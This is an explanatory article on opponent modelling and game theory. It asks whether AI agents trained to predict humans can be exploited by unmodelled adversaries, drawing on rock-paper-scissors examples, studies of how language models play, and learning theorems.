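# Is an AI that can predict humans but not other agents exposed to adversaries it has not modelled?

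## What does it mean to predict humans but not other agents?

Opponent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to predict other decision-makers. A chess program may estimate which mistakes its opponent tends to make, and a self-driving car has to predict whether the van ahead will pull out. The name comes from early work on competitive games, but the methods also apply to partners and bystanders. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines such a model as a function that takes in some part of what has happened so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its class of behaviour.

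A program can learn that function from records of people and may come to predict people very well. Other software need not behave as people do. A trading program or a negotiating agent may pursue a goal that no person in the records had, or choose its actions by a method that no person uses. A model built on people can then forecast badly. These errors may do no harm, but they can also lead an agent that relies on the model to lose repeatedly to an opponent that has learned the agent's strategy. Some terms from game theory help distinguish these outcomes.

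### The basic terms

An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a person, a poker program, or a script that bids in auctions. Its policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Its opponent model is its internal prediction of what another agent will do, given what has happened so far. This prediction is a belief, and two agents with the same belief can act on it very differently.

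A best response is the policy that does best against a particular opponent policy. An agent that fully trusts its opponent model plays a best response to that model, and Albrecht and Stone warn that other agents may be able to exploit such a policy if the model is inaccurate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

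In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal, but each wants a better price. This difference affects how useful an equilibrium policy is to an agent that knows nothing about its opponent. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium. A player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least that value against any opponent, human or not.

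Mixed-motive games and games with many players generally don't offer this protection. There, an equilibrium is a property of everyone's policies together, so one player can follow its part of an equilibrium that nobody else is playing. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that a game can also have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, so two opponents may each play their part in a different one. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but knowing this does not tell either driver which side the other will choose.

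For two-player zero-sum games, exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. In the form that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives,

exploitability of π = v − min u(π, σ), with the minimum taken over every policy σ the opponent could play.

Here π is the policy under examination, u(π, σ) is what it earns on average against σ, and v is the value of the game to the player who uses π. Since the game is zero-sum, the result is also how much more than the game's value the best possible opponent can win. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. (Some authors average or sum the figure over both seats at the table, so numbers from different papers do not always compare directly.)

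Exploitability measures the worst case, regardless of how hard that case is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess player whom one clever line of play can beat, and who is therefore exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. Results against ordinary opponents, on the other hand, can understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game that researchers use for testing. A player close to equilibrium beat the agent by 0.72 a game. An exact best response would win about 2.4 a game (4.78 summed over the two seats), which makes the agent slightly more exploitable than one that acts at random.

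### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is zero-sum, its value is 0, and the equilibrium policy is to play each move a third of the time.

Suppose an agent has correctly learned from many games with people that they play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Paper then earns 0.4 from people's rocks and loses 0.3 to their scissors, an average of 0.1 a round. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.1. The agent's best response is therefore to play paper every round, rather than just more often, because any other move earns less on average.

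| Policy | Against people | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) uses "gain" for what a policy earns above the game's value against a particular model. Always playing paper has a gain of 0.1 and an exploitability of 1. People's policy has an exploitability of 0.1, since no policy does better against it than always playing paper. So by exploiting people's small weakness, the agent becomes ten times as exploitable as they are.

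Whether that is a bad bargain depends on whom it meets. Let q be the share of rounds against an adversary who always plays scissors, with people on the other side of the rest. The agent that always plays paper then earns on average

0.1 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.1 − 1.1q.

Equal mixing earns 0 against every opponent. The two policies break even when the share of such adversaries is q = 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9%. Above that share, the agent would do better to mix equally than to use its model of people, even if that model is perfectly accurate.

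More generally, if a policy gains g a round against the opponents it models and loses l a round to an adversary, it breaks even when adversaries make up g/(g + l) of its rounds, so a smaller gain against people lowers the share of adversaries it can face without losing overall. If people played rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, paper would gain 0.4 a round. Since an adversary would win 1 a round by playing scissors, the agent would break even with adversaries in 2 rounds out of 7.

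q can be higher than adversaries' share of the population, because people who lose 0.1 a round to the paper player have no reason to come back, whereas adversaries return to win 1 a round. Suppose adversaries are only 1% of the population, but each plays the paper player ten times as often as a person does. They then account for 10 of every 109 rounds, or about 9.2%, which is above the threshold. The share an agent faces depends partly on its own policy, and it can rise after deployment even if nobody builds another adversary.

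Equal mixing is not obviously the wise choice, because it never wins anything from people. Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends towards pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, when real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating. Below 1 in 11, they are right about this game. An agent can also hedge by playing paper only somewhat more often than the other moves, which reduces both the gain and the possible loss.

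### Four ways to fall outside a model

In the example, the agent knew the rules and the opponent's possible moves and aim, and was wrong only about how the opponent would play. Outside a toy game, an opponent can differ from what the agent expects in other ways too. An agent's hypothesis set is all the kinds of opponent it considers possible. An unmodelled adversary is an opponent with conflicting interests whose behaviour matches nothing in that set.

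An AI that can predict humans may not know what another kind of agent wants. Adversarial risk analysis is a way to advise one side of a contest by putting probabilities on everything that side does not know about the other. Banks and colleagues, who work in this field, use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for not knowing an opponent's preferences, beliefs or resources. In their main example, Daphne and Apollo bid for a first edition in a sealed-bid auction. Daphne does not know what the book is worth to Apollo or how much money he has. She can put probabilities on both, but only if the truth lies within the range she has considered. If the other bidder is a program whose sole purpose is to make Daphne overpay, estimating what the book is worth to a collector will not predict its bids.

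An opponent with familiar aims may still reason in an unfamiliar way, which Banks and colleagues treat separately as "concept uncertainty". Apollo might compute an equilibrium, bid a fixed fraction of what he would be willing to pay, or follow some other rule. In one version, Daphne assumes that Apollo optimises his bid against a simple model of her, which implies that he bids 90% of his true value. She believes that this value is between $140 and $200, most likely near $170, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If Apollo were replaced by a program that always bids its full value, the peak of her forecast would be about $17 too low, even if her beliefs about the value were right.

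People are most regular in how deeply they reason about an opponent. A bidder at level 0 does not think about the opponent, a bidder at level 1 assumes an opponent at level 0, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A model of people can safely stop at level 2, but a program could reason beyond it.

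The opponent may also have moves that the agent has never thought of. Standard game theory assumes that every player knows what every other player could do. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops that assumption, and mentions weapons technology that an enemy does not know exists and hedging strategies that some investors have never heard of. Its opening example is a game with two players, A and B. A can end the game at once, and both get 1, or pass the turn to B. If B then plays "across", A gets 0 and B gets 2. B also has a move, "down", that would make passing worthwhile for A, and when both players know about both moves, there is an equilibrium in which A passes and B plays down. If A does not know about "down", it expects to get 0 by passing, so it rationally ends the game, even though it has put no wrong probability on anything it considered.

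Feinberg (2005), in *Games with Incomplete Awareness*, and in later work distinguishes a move that a player is unaware of from one to which the player assigns zero probability. A game with unawareness can be translated into one in which players merely hold probabilities, but Feinberg shows that the equilibria of the translated game allow behaviour that the original rules out. Halpern and Rêgo offer a partial remedy for a player who suspects that something is missing. The player adds a "virtual" move to its picture of the game, a placeholder for whatever the opponent might do, with a rough estimate of the resulting payoff. They compare this to the way a chess program stops searching at some depth and scores the position it has reached. Chess players know every legal move but are unaware of most of the consequences, so an agent can be unaware in this sense even when the rules are public.

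Finally, the model may leave the other agent out. In Feinberg's games, a player may not know that another player exists. In practice, the omission usually comes from how engineers set up the problem. Albrecht and Stone found that nearly all the methods they surveyed assume a fixed number of agents, all present from the start, whereas in many real systems agents come and go without notice.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the fullest account of what follows from such omissions. Every learned model simplifies, and Manheim observes that many systems do so by treating other agents' behaviour as noise or by assuming that no adversary exists. A system can average out noise, which pushes results up about as often as down, but it cannot average out an adversary's actions, because those depend on where the system is weak.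 In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim wants some quantity to be high but sees only a noisy reading of it. The opponent can see how noisy each case is, and steers the victim towards cases where a high reading is poor evidence of a high quantity. The victim keeps choosing the highest readings, as it would have done without an opponent, and gets less and less of what it wanted.

Manheim sorts the resulting failures into five modes:

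- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible, for example by spending on a fight over resources what they could have spent on using them.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent selects the cases in which the victim's model does badly. Manheim's real-world case is Enron, which could plan power-plant maintenance so as to move electricity prices, because it knew the procedure by which the market set them.
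- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
- Goal co-option: an opponent gains control of the machinery the victim runs on and alters its objective, its data or its output.

Manheim's paper classifies these failures and illustrates them with toy models and examples, but it does not measure how often they happen. He judged the failures seen by 2019 to be minimally disruptive. He also suggests that agents with more accurate opponent models will manipulate simpler agents. This is plausible, but he says only that the pattern seems to hold and does not test it, though the scissors player needed to know only that its victim plays paper.

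### Being wrong and being beaten

Two of the five modes involve no adversary. Manheim's example of accidental steering is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon. Each set its price by applying a simple formula to the other's price, until an unremarkable biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. Neither program predicted the other's behavior, but neither was trying to beat the other. Agents that fail to predict each other can do badly together whatever their interests are, but one can exploit the other only if their interests conflict and the victim's policy is exploitable.

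Rock-paper-scissors shows that prediction error and loss are only loosely related. The agent's model of people gives rock 40% and paper and scissors 30% each, so the agent plays paper. An opponent who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors surprise it equally, but it ties with the first and loses a point every round to the second. An opponent who always plays rock also differs from the people it has modelled, yet the agent wins every round. An agent that chooses randomly among the three moves with equal probability may have no opponent model, and no opponent can beat it on average.

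Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured the same looseness in a simulated ground war, a two-player zero-sum game in which each side moves forces around a map. They gave two planning programs opponent models of varying accuracy. One planner, a rolling-horizon evolutionary algorithm, generates a short sequence of orders and improves it by random mutation. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching tree of possible continuations. In one set of trials, the real opponent was a scripted player that attacked only when it outnumbered the enemy ten to one. The evolutionary planner gained from its model when the model put the required odds at nine or ten to one. With any lower figure, it did worse than with no model, when it simply assumed that the enemy would not move. Because the tree-search planner used the model differently, it gained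 from every version, however inaccurate.

In a round-robin tournament against varied opponents, the evolutionary planner won 57.0% of its games with no opponent model and between 51.1% and 53.9% with one of the scripted models. This is slightly at odds with Manheim's warning, since the version with no opponent model did best. Goodman and Lucas had tuned one scripted player to do well against this planner, and it won only 46.4% of its games against the version with no model, but they had searched over just three settings of a simple script. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit particular flaws in those opponents but can be exploited themselves. A win rate against opponents that aren't looking for weaknesses is therefore weak evidence of how an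 agent would do against an adversary searching for them.

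## Do models of human behaviour also predict AI agents?

The agent in the rock-paper-scissors example knew how people play and lost to an opponent that played differently. Whether real software agents differ enough from people to cause the same problem is an empirical question. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are a hard case for the premise that software behaves differently from people. Because they learn from human text, a model of people probably has a better chance of predicting them than any other software agents.

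### Models of how people play

Behavioural game theory studies how people play games in experiments, and tries to capture the regular ways they depart from equilibrium. In one of its standard tests, the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly, and all know that the others do, everyone picks 0. In experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first guess was 36.7.

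Level-k models explain such guesses with the same levels of reasoning as in the auction example. A level-0 player guesses 50 on average, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches the equilibrium of 0 only as k grows without limit.

In cognitive hierarchy models, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, each player believes that the others are spread over all the levels below its own. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1 expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, instead of the 22.2 that level-k predicts.

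These models describe a single round. For repeated games, Camerer and Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction in 1999. Each move has a score, its attraction, and the player chooses moves with higher attractions more often. After round t, the attraction of move j becomes

A_j(t) = [φ N(t−1) A_j(t−1) + w_j π_j(t)] / N(t), where N(t) = ρ N(t−1) + 1.

Here π_j(t) is what move j earned in that round, or would have earned against the opponent's move. The weight w_j is 1 for the move actually played and δ for the others. N(t) measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ set how fast old results fade. If a player with no history, N(0) = 0 and δ = 0.5 plays paper and loses to scissors, paper's attraction becomes −1 and rock's becomes 0.5, because rock would have won. The player would ignore the moves it didn't play if δ were 0, and learn as much from them as from the move it played if δ were 1.

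Other models learn nearly everything from records of human behaviour. Maia, a family of chess programs released in 2020, learned from online games between people to predict the move that a player of a given strength will make, including mistakes, whereas an ordinary chess engine looks for the best move. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human choices in general. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The result, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% on the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.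 It also predicted choices well in a gambling task with three options, although none of the gambling tasks in its training had exactly three.

Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur shares people's difficulty in predicting artificial agents. An earlier study had asked participants to predict the responses of either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics in four economic games. Given the same task, Centaur predicted 64% of the human responses correctly and 35% of the artificial ones. The original participants had also predicted the human responses more accurately.

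This is close to a direct test of the premise, and the gap is large. But Centaur was simulating a human participant, so its low score partly reflects how well it copies people's difficulty in predicting machines. The same network might predict artificial agents well if trained on them. An agent that used Centaur unchanged as its opponent model would probably have the same weakness, at least against opponents like the one in that study.

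### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in more detail. Its human data came from a 2024 study by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. A win paid 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is not strictly zero-sum with these payoffs, but choosing each move at random with equal probability is still the equilibrium, and it wins a third of the rounds on average against any opponent.

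Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest cycled from rock to paper to scissors, and the hardest chose its next move based on the last result and how it had last changed its own move. A player who knew the rule could win about nine rounds in ten. The other eight bots counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the player's next move and played whatever beat it.

Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same games: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices in total, and received the rules and the full history before each move.

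The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they worked out the fixed bots' rules sooner. Towards the end of a game, people won about as often as these models. No player did much better than chance against the hardest fixed bot. Against the next two hardest, people and GPT OSS also stayed near chance, while the other three models did better. Against the two toughest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS won less often than they would have by choosing moves at random with equal probability, so the bots were exploiting them. The other models did slightly better than random play would have. GPT OSS got worse as games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it cannot make good use of a long history.

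Wang and colleagues studied how the players differed using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. Each program used the game so far to assign probabilities to the player's possible next moves. Programs could have up to ten adjustable parameters, and the search favoured those that were accurate and simple. Accuracy is roughly the probability a program typically gave to the move the player made. Giving every move equal probability scores 0.333 for every player, while the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

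AlphaEvolve's best programs predicted people and all four language models better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction did. They matched a neural network on people and GPT OSS and beat it on the other three language models. Wang and colleagues then compared the contents of the simplest programs that scored within 0.005 of the best for each kind of player.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
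|---|---|---|
| What it tracks about the opponent | How often the opponent plays each move (3 numbers) | Which move the opponent plays after each of its own moves (3 × 3 numbers) |
| Learns from moves it did not play | No | Yes |
| Speed of learning depends on | Whether the result was better or worse than expected | Whether the round was a win |
| Habits | Repeating its last move | Repeating its last move, or switching to the move that beats it |

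The first row matters most, according to Wang and colleagues. A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so a tally of its moves doesn't reveal the cycle. A table of which move follows which reveals it within a few rounds. The human program also keeps a value for each of its own moves given what happened in the previous round, which is presumably how it can do well against such a bot. GPT 5.1's program looked back two moves instead of one. None of the programs allowed for an opponent that models them in return, so all five kinds of player were at level 1 in level-k terms. In this game, the stronger language models tracked more of the opponent's pattern than people did, and their results can be explained without deeper reasoning.

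Wang and colleagues also tried the human program on the language models' games. It predicted each model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs likewise predicted people worse than the human program did. But before each trial they refitted the program's parameters to the player it was about to predict, so they were testing whether the form of the human program suits a language model after being tuned on that model's games. An agent that had learned only from people would have had no such tuning when it first met GPT 5.1, and would presumably predict it worse.

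The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, and swapping them lowered accuracy by at most 0.017. GPT OSS's program did not predict the other players well. An agent could probably predict several leading language models by adding one of the Gemini or GPT 5.1 programs to its hypothesis set, but it would still be wrong about GPT OSS.

All of this evidence comes from one game and from models that Wang and colleagues queried in November and December 2025. Newer models may play differently. Wang and colleagues note that in an earlier study with 10-round games, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people, so a predictor fitted to those models would soon have been out of date. They also disclose that they were all employed by Google during the study, and Google makes two of the four models as well as AlphaEvolve. They fitted one set of parameters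 to hundreds of different people, but each language model's games came from a single model. Pooling people with different habits can make them look like one player with a vague strategy, so some of the human program's simplicity may come from the averaging. Wang and colleagues expect that expert players would need a more elaborate program.

### How many steps ahead language models think

The beauty contest gives a player more reason to think several levels deep than rock-paper-scissors against bots does. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave it to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. The larger models mostly guessed lower, as they would if they reasoned at a higher level, but there were exceptions. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 almost every time. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100,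 so the model may have started from the top of the range. A level-k model of people that starts from 50 has no level that gives this answer.

The guesses were also distributed differently. People's guesses cluster between about 22 and 33, with a smaller cluster at 50 and above, whereas each Qwen model's guesses were concentrated on one or two numbers. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, only spread the guesses out around those numbers.

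More capable models guess lower numbers. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading language models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. An agent that has learned Nagel's average of 36.7 would guess 24.5. Among models that average 18, the target is 12, so a rival that predicted this average would guess 12 and win.

Teo's second game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players get 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group gains from every contribution, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and then give less each round. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the models, average contributions rose at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens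 a round. A forecaster who started with the right first-round figure and then applied the human trend would be wrong by 9 or 10 tokens out of 20 in the last round. The forecaster would be underestimating the models' generosity, so this is an error about partners as much as about opponents.

Teo's explanation is that a language model picks a reasoning level according to the type of game and then keeps it, without revising its view of the other players during the game. The 32-billion-parameter model did give 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end. But it kept giving as usual at all but one temperature setting when Teo announced the final round, after which players can no longer reward or punish each other.

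That may be true only of small models. Teo's paper is a working draft by an independent researcher and covers one family of models that was already old in 2026. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) of 25 models on 38 games, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game. Teo suggests that planning back from a known end appears only in models larger than those in the draft. Cooperation varied 48-fold across Affonso's models. The evidence for a fixed reasoning level is therefore thin, but there seems to be better evidence that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

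### What carries over from people

It is reasonable to think that models of human behaviour transfer in part to AI agents, because language models learn a good deal about how people choose from what people write. Before its extra training, the Llama model underneath Centaur predicted participants almost as well as the specialised psychological models (about 56% against 57% on the measure above). An agent built on such a network draws on the same knowledge when it acts, although being able to predict people does not mean it will act like them.

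Some of the results above also support partial transfer. Extended experience-weighted attraction comes from research on people, but after Wang and colleagues fitted it to the language models' games, it predicted them substantially better than the assumption of equal mixing. The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro share most of their parts, including a tendency to repeat the last move. In the public goods game, the largest Qwen model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token that the others gave on average, compared with the usual range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who match others' contributions. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on 144 two-player games with two moves per player. For GPT-OSS, a cognitive hierarchy model had a marginally lower prediction error than the measure the paper uses to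 compare all its players.

Models of human behaviour are a sensible starting point for predicting a language model, and much better than nothing. But the successful fits came after researchers had tuned the human model on the language model's own choices. The general form of the model seems to transfer, but its parameters have to be learned again. An agent can learn them if it meets the same opponent many times at low stakes, but hardly in a one-off negotiation.

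The case also covers only language models. A poker program that learned by self-play was not trained on human text, and an exploiter need not be either. Teo reads the literature as showing that more capable language models play closer to equilibrium and less like people. If that continues, equilibrium analysis might predict their play better than models of human behaviour do in some games, although it did badly in rock-paper-scissors, where the language models were exploiting predictable bots.

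### How far past behaviour can determine a forecast

Collecting records of AI agents as well as people would fill part of the gap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that a gap can remain even with unlimited records of the very agent one wants to predict, if that agent enters a new situation. Their result, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, rests on four assumptions:

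- The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, which covers what would happen if something in the world were changed.
- It chooses whatever does best according to that model.
- Its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where the observer watched it. The paper calls such an agent "grounded".
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has seen the results of every available decision.

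These assumptions favour the observer. Even so, several causal models can fit everything the observer has seen but give different predictions for the new situation, and the observer can't tell which of them the agent has.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have controlled blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. This gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 as a proportion of all patients. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that controls blood pressure. What will the AI prescribe?

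Nothing has changed for the 40%. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is controlled, so the AI may believe that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall lead can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either prescription.

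In this simple form, if the new situation made up a share p of the records and one decision led another by g there, the agent's estimate of the lead lies between g − (1 − p) and g + (1 − p). The observer can rule out the weaker decision only if g is greater than 1 − p. Because g can't exceed p, the observer can't rule anything out if the situation made up half of the records or less, however one-sided the results were.

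Records from several different settings narrow the range, and so does knowledge of which causes affect which outcomes. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no decision can be ruled out whatever the records contain. Bellot and colleagues also loosen their assumptions one at a time. An agent that optimises only roughly is harder to predict, because a decision has to be worse by some margin before the agent will reliably avoid it. For errors in the agent's beliefs or uncertainty about its goal, the medical example gives these limits:

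| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible lead of B over A | Lowest possible lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's beliefs are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent has its own measure of success, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing is known about how the agent's goal relates to recorded successes | −1 | −1 |

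The last row applies to an unmodelled adversary with an unknown goal. Leads can only range from −1 to 1, so in this case the records provide no information about what the agent will prefer.

The theorems also apply to people, if they fit the assumptions. People are easier to forecast in practice because their aims are mostly familiar and other people have usually been in the new situation already. The bounds concern what an observer can prove, and a forecaster willing to guess can often do much better, as Centaur does in experiments it was not trained on. Such a guess assumes that the next agent will resemble the earlier ones, which is a reasonable assumption about another person but a much weaker one about a program whose training and goal the forecaster does not know.

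## Can an agent learn to predict any opponent it meets?

An agent that plays the same opponent for hundreds of rounds doesn't have to rely on records of other agents. It can start with a guess about the opponent and correct it as they play. Game theorists have proved that this works under one condition, but also that the condition is hard to meet when the opponent is learning too.

### Types and updating

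In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to analyse games in which players don't know each other's aims. Each player has a type, which covers whatever that player knows and the others don't, such as its payoffs and beliefs. The types are drawn at random before play begins, from a distribution that everyone knows. A player who doesn't know what its opponent wants can then assign a probability to each type the opponent might be. People who build opponent models often use "type" more loosely, to mean a complete policy that the opponent may be following. The agent's hypothesis set is then a list of types, and its prior is the probability it gives each of them at the start.

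After every round, the agent uses Bayesian updating: it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made the observed move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent from the rock-paper-scissors example gives equal odds to two types: "human", which plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, and "random", which plays each move a third of the time. Each rock multiplies the odds on "human" by 1.2, and each paper or scissors multiplies them by 0.9. If the opponent really is a person, the odds typically reach only about 2.6 to 1 after 100 rounds, because the two types behave so similarly. This uncertainty doesn't hurt the agent's results, because it plays paper throughout, which is the best move against people.

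### Learning from the wrong list

Now let the opponent be an adversary that plays rock 10% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 80%. Neither type describes it. On a logarithmic scale, each paper or scissors moves the agent 0.105 towards "random", and each rock moves it 0.182 back towards "human". The average movement is

0.9 × 0.105 − 0.1 × 0.182 ≈ 0.077

a round in favour of "random", measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. After 100 rounds the expected movement is about 7.7 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 2,100 to 1. So the agent becomes sure that it is playing "random" much faster than it would have recognised a person.

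This hardly helps it choose a move. Every move earns 0 on average against a "random" opponent, so the agent's preference between moves depends only on the "human" type. Let w be the probability it still assigns to "human". It values paper at 0.1w, rock at 0 and scissors at −0.1w, so it prefers paper as long as w is above 0. After 100 rounds it expects to win about 0.00005 a round. It actually loses 0.7 a round with paper, while rock would win 0.7.

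An agent could instead play all three moves with equal probability whenever the move it rates highest leads by less than, say, 0.001 points a round. It would stop playing only paper after about 60 rounds, when it was about 42 points down, and break even from then on. But it would never learn to favour rock, because nothing on its list makes rock the best move.

The agent's list must include the adversary's true policy, but a tiny prior probability is enough. If the agent gives that policy a prior of one in a million and splits the rest equally between "human" and "random", it will typically switch to rock after about 20 rounds. It will have lost about 14 points by then, but will win 0.7 points a round afterward as long as the adversary doesn't change its play.

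### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved a general version of this in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Any number of players repeat the same game forever. Each one knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff, giving less weight to later rounds. The result requires each player's beliefs to give a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the real policies. A player can meet this condition by giving some probability, however small, to the exact policies that the others are using. Game theorists call this a grain of truth.

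If the condition holds for a player, that player's forecasts of the game become accurate. If it holds for every player, their policies also approach an equilibrium, with each coming within any chosen margin ε of a best response.

A tiny probability is enough because the agent's forecast is a weighted average of its types' forecasts. If the true type has prior weight w, the agent gives every possible history at least w times its true probability. The expected total shortfall of its forecasts relative to the truth is therefore at most ln(1/w) nats, however long the game lasts. For a prior of one in a million, that limit is 13.8 nats. The agent with only the types "human" and "random" falls short by at least 0.46 nats in every round against the scissors player, so its total passes 13.8 nats after about 30 rounds and keeps growing.

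An agent can forecast a game accurately without knowing its opponent's policy. It learns how the opponent responds to the moves it makes, but may stay completely wrong about how the opponent would respond to other moves. For example, an agent that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors might never find out that its opponent would punish it for playing rock.

### Why the list leaves out good opponents

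Even a very long list may not meet the condition. The agent could allow for every fixed mix of rock, paper and scissors, for example, and would then learn to beat the scissors player. But if its opponent reasons in the same way, each player keeps a tally of the other's moves and plays the best response to it. Each then plays a definite move in nearly every round and switches moves as the tally changes. Neither is using a fixed mix, so neither is on the other's list, and each is in effect certain that the other is less sophisticated than itself.

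Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this happens in many repeated games. If players optimise, and their beliefs are diverse in a particular sense, each will choose a policy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, restates the problem as a conflict between three properties of the players' hypothesis sets:

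- Learnability: if each player uses a policy that the other considers possible, both players' forecasts become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- Consistency: each player has a policy that is (at least nearly) a best response to its own beliefs and that the other player considers possible.
- Diversity: the sets are not arbitrarily narrow. A set that contains a randomising policy also contains a roughly similar one that doesn't randomise. If one player's set contains a non-randomising policy, the other's contains policies that make the same calculation and then relabel the answer, for example by playing paper wherever the original would play rock.

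For a large class of games, no beliefs have all three. The proof is easiest to follow in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent thinks the agent might use some non-randomising policy S. Diversity means that the agent's own set contains a relabelled copy of S that always plays the move that beats S's next move. Nachbar calls this copy the "evil twin" of S. If the agent used S against the evil twin, learnability means that it would learn to forecast the twin's moves and see that S would keep losing. An optimising agent would then abandon S, so S can't have been a best response to its beliefs. The same argument rules out every other non-randomising policy that the opponent considered. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomising policy can be nearly optimal only if the moves it often makes are nearly optimal. A non-randomising version would then be nearly optimal too, and that version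 has an evil twin.

The theorem covers rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies and many coordination games, however much the players care about the future. (In a coordination game, where the players want to match each other or to avoid matching, the evil twin may make the same moves as the original.) If the players care very little about later rounds, the theorem covers every game in which neither side has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other side does. It does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma between impatient players, because defecting is always best for them.

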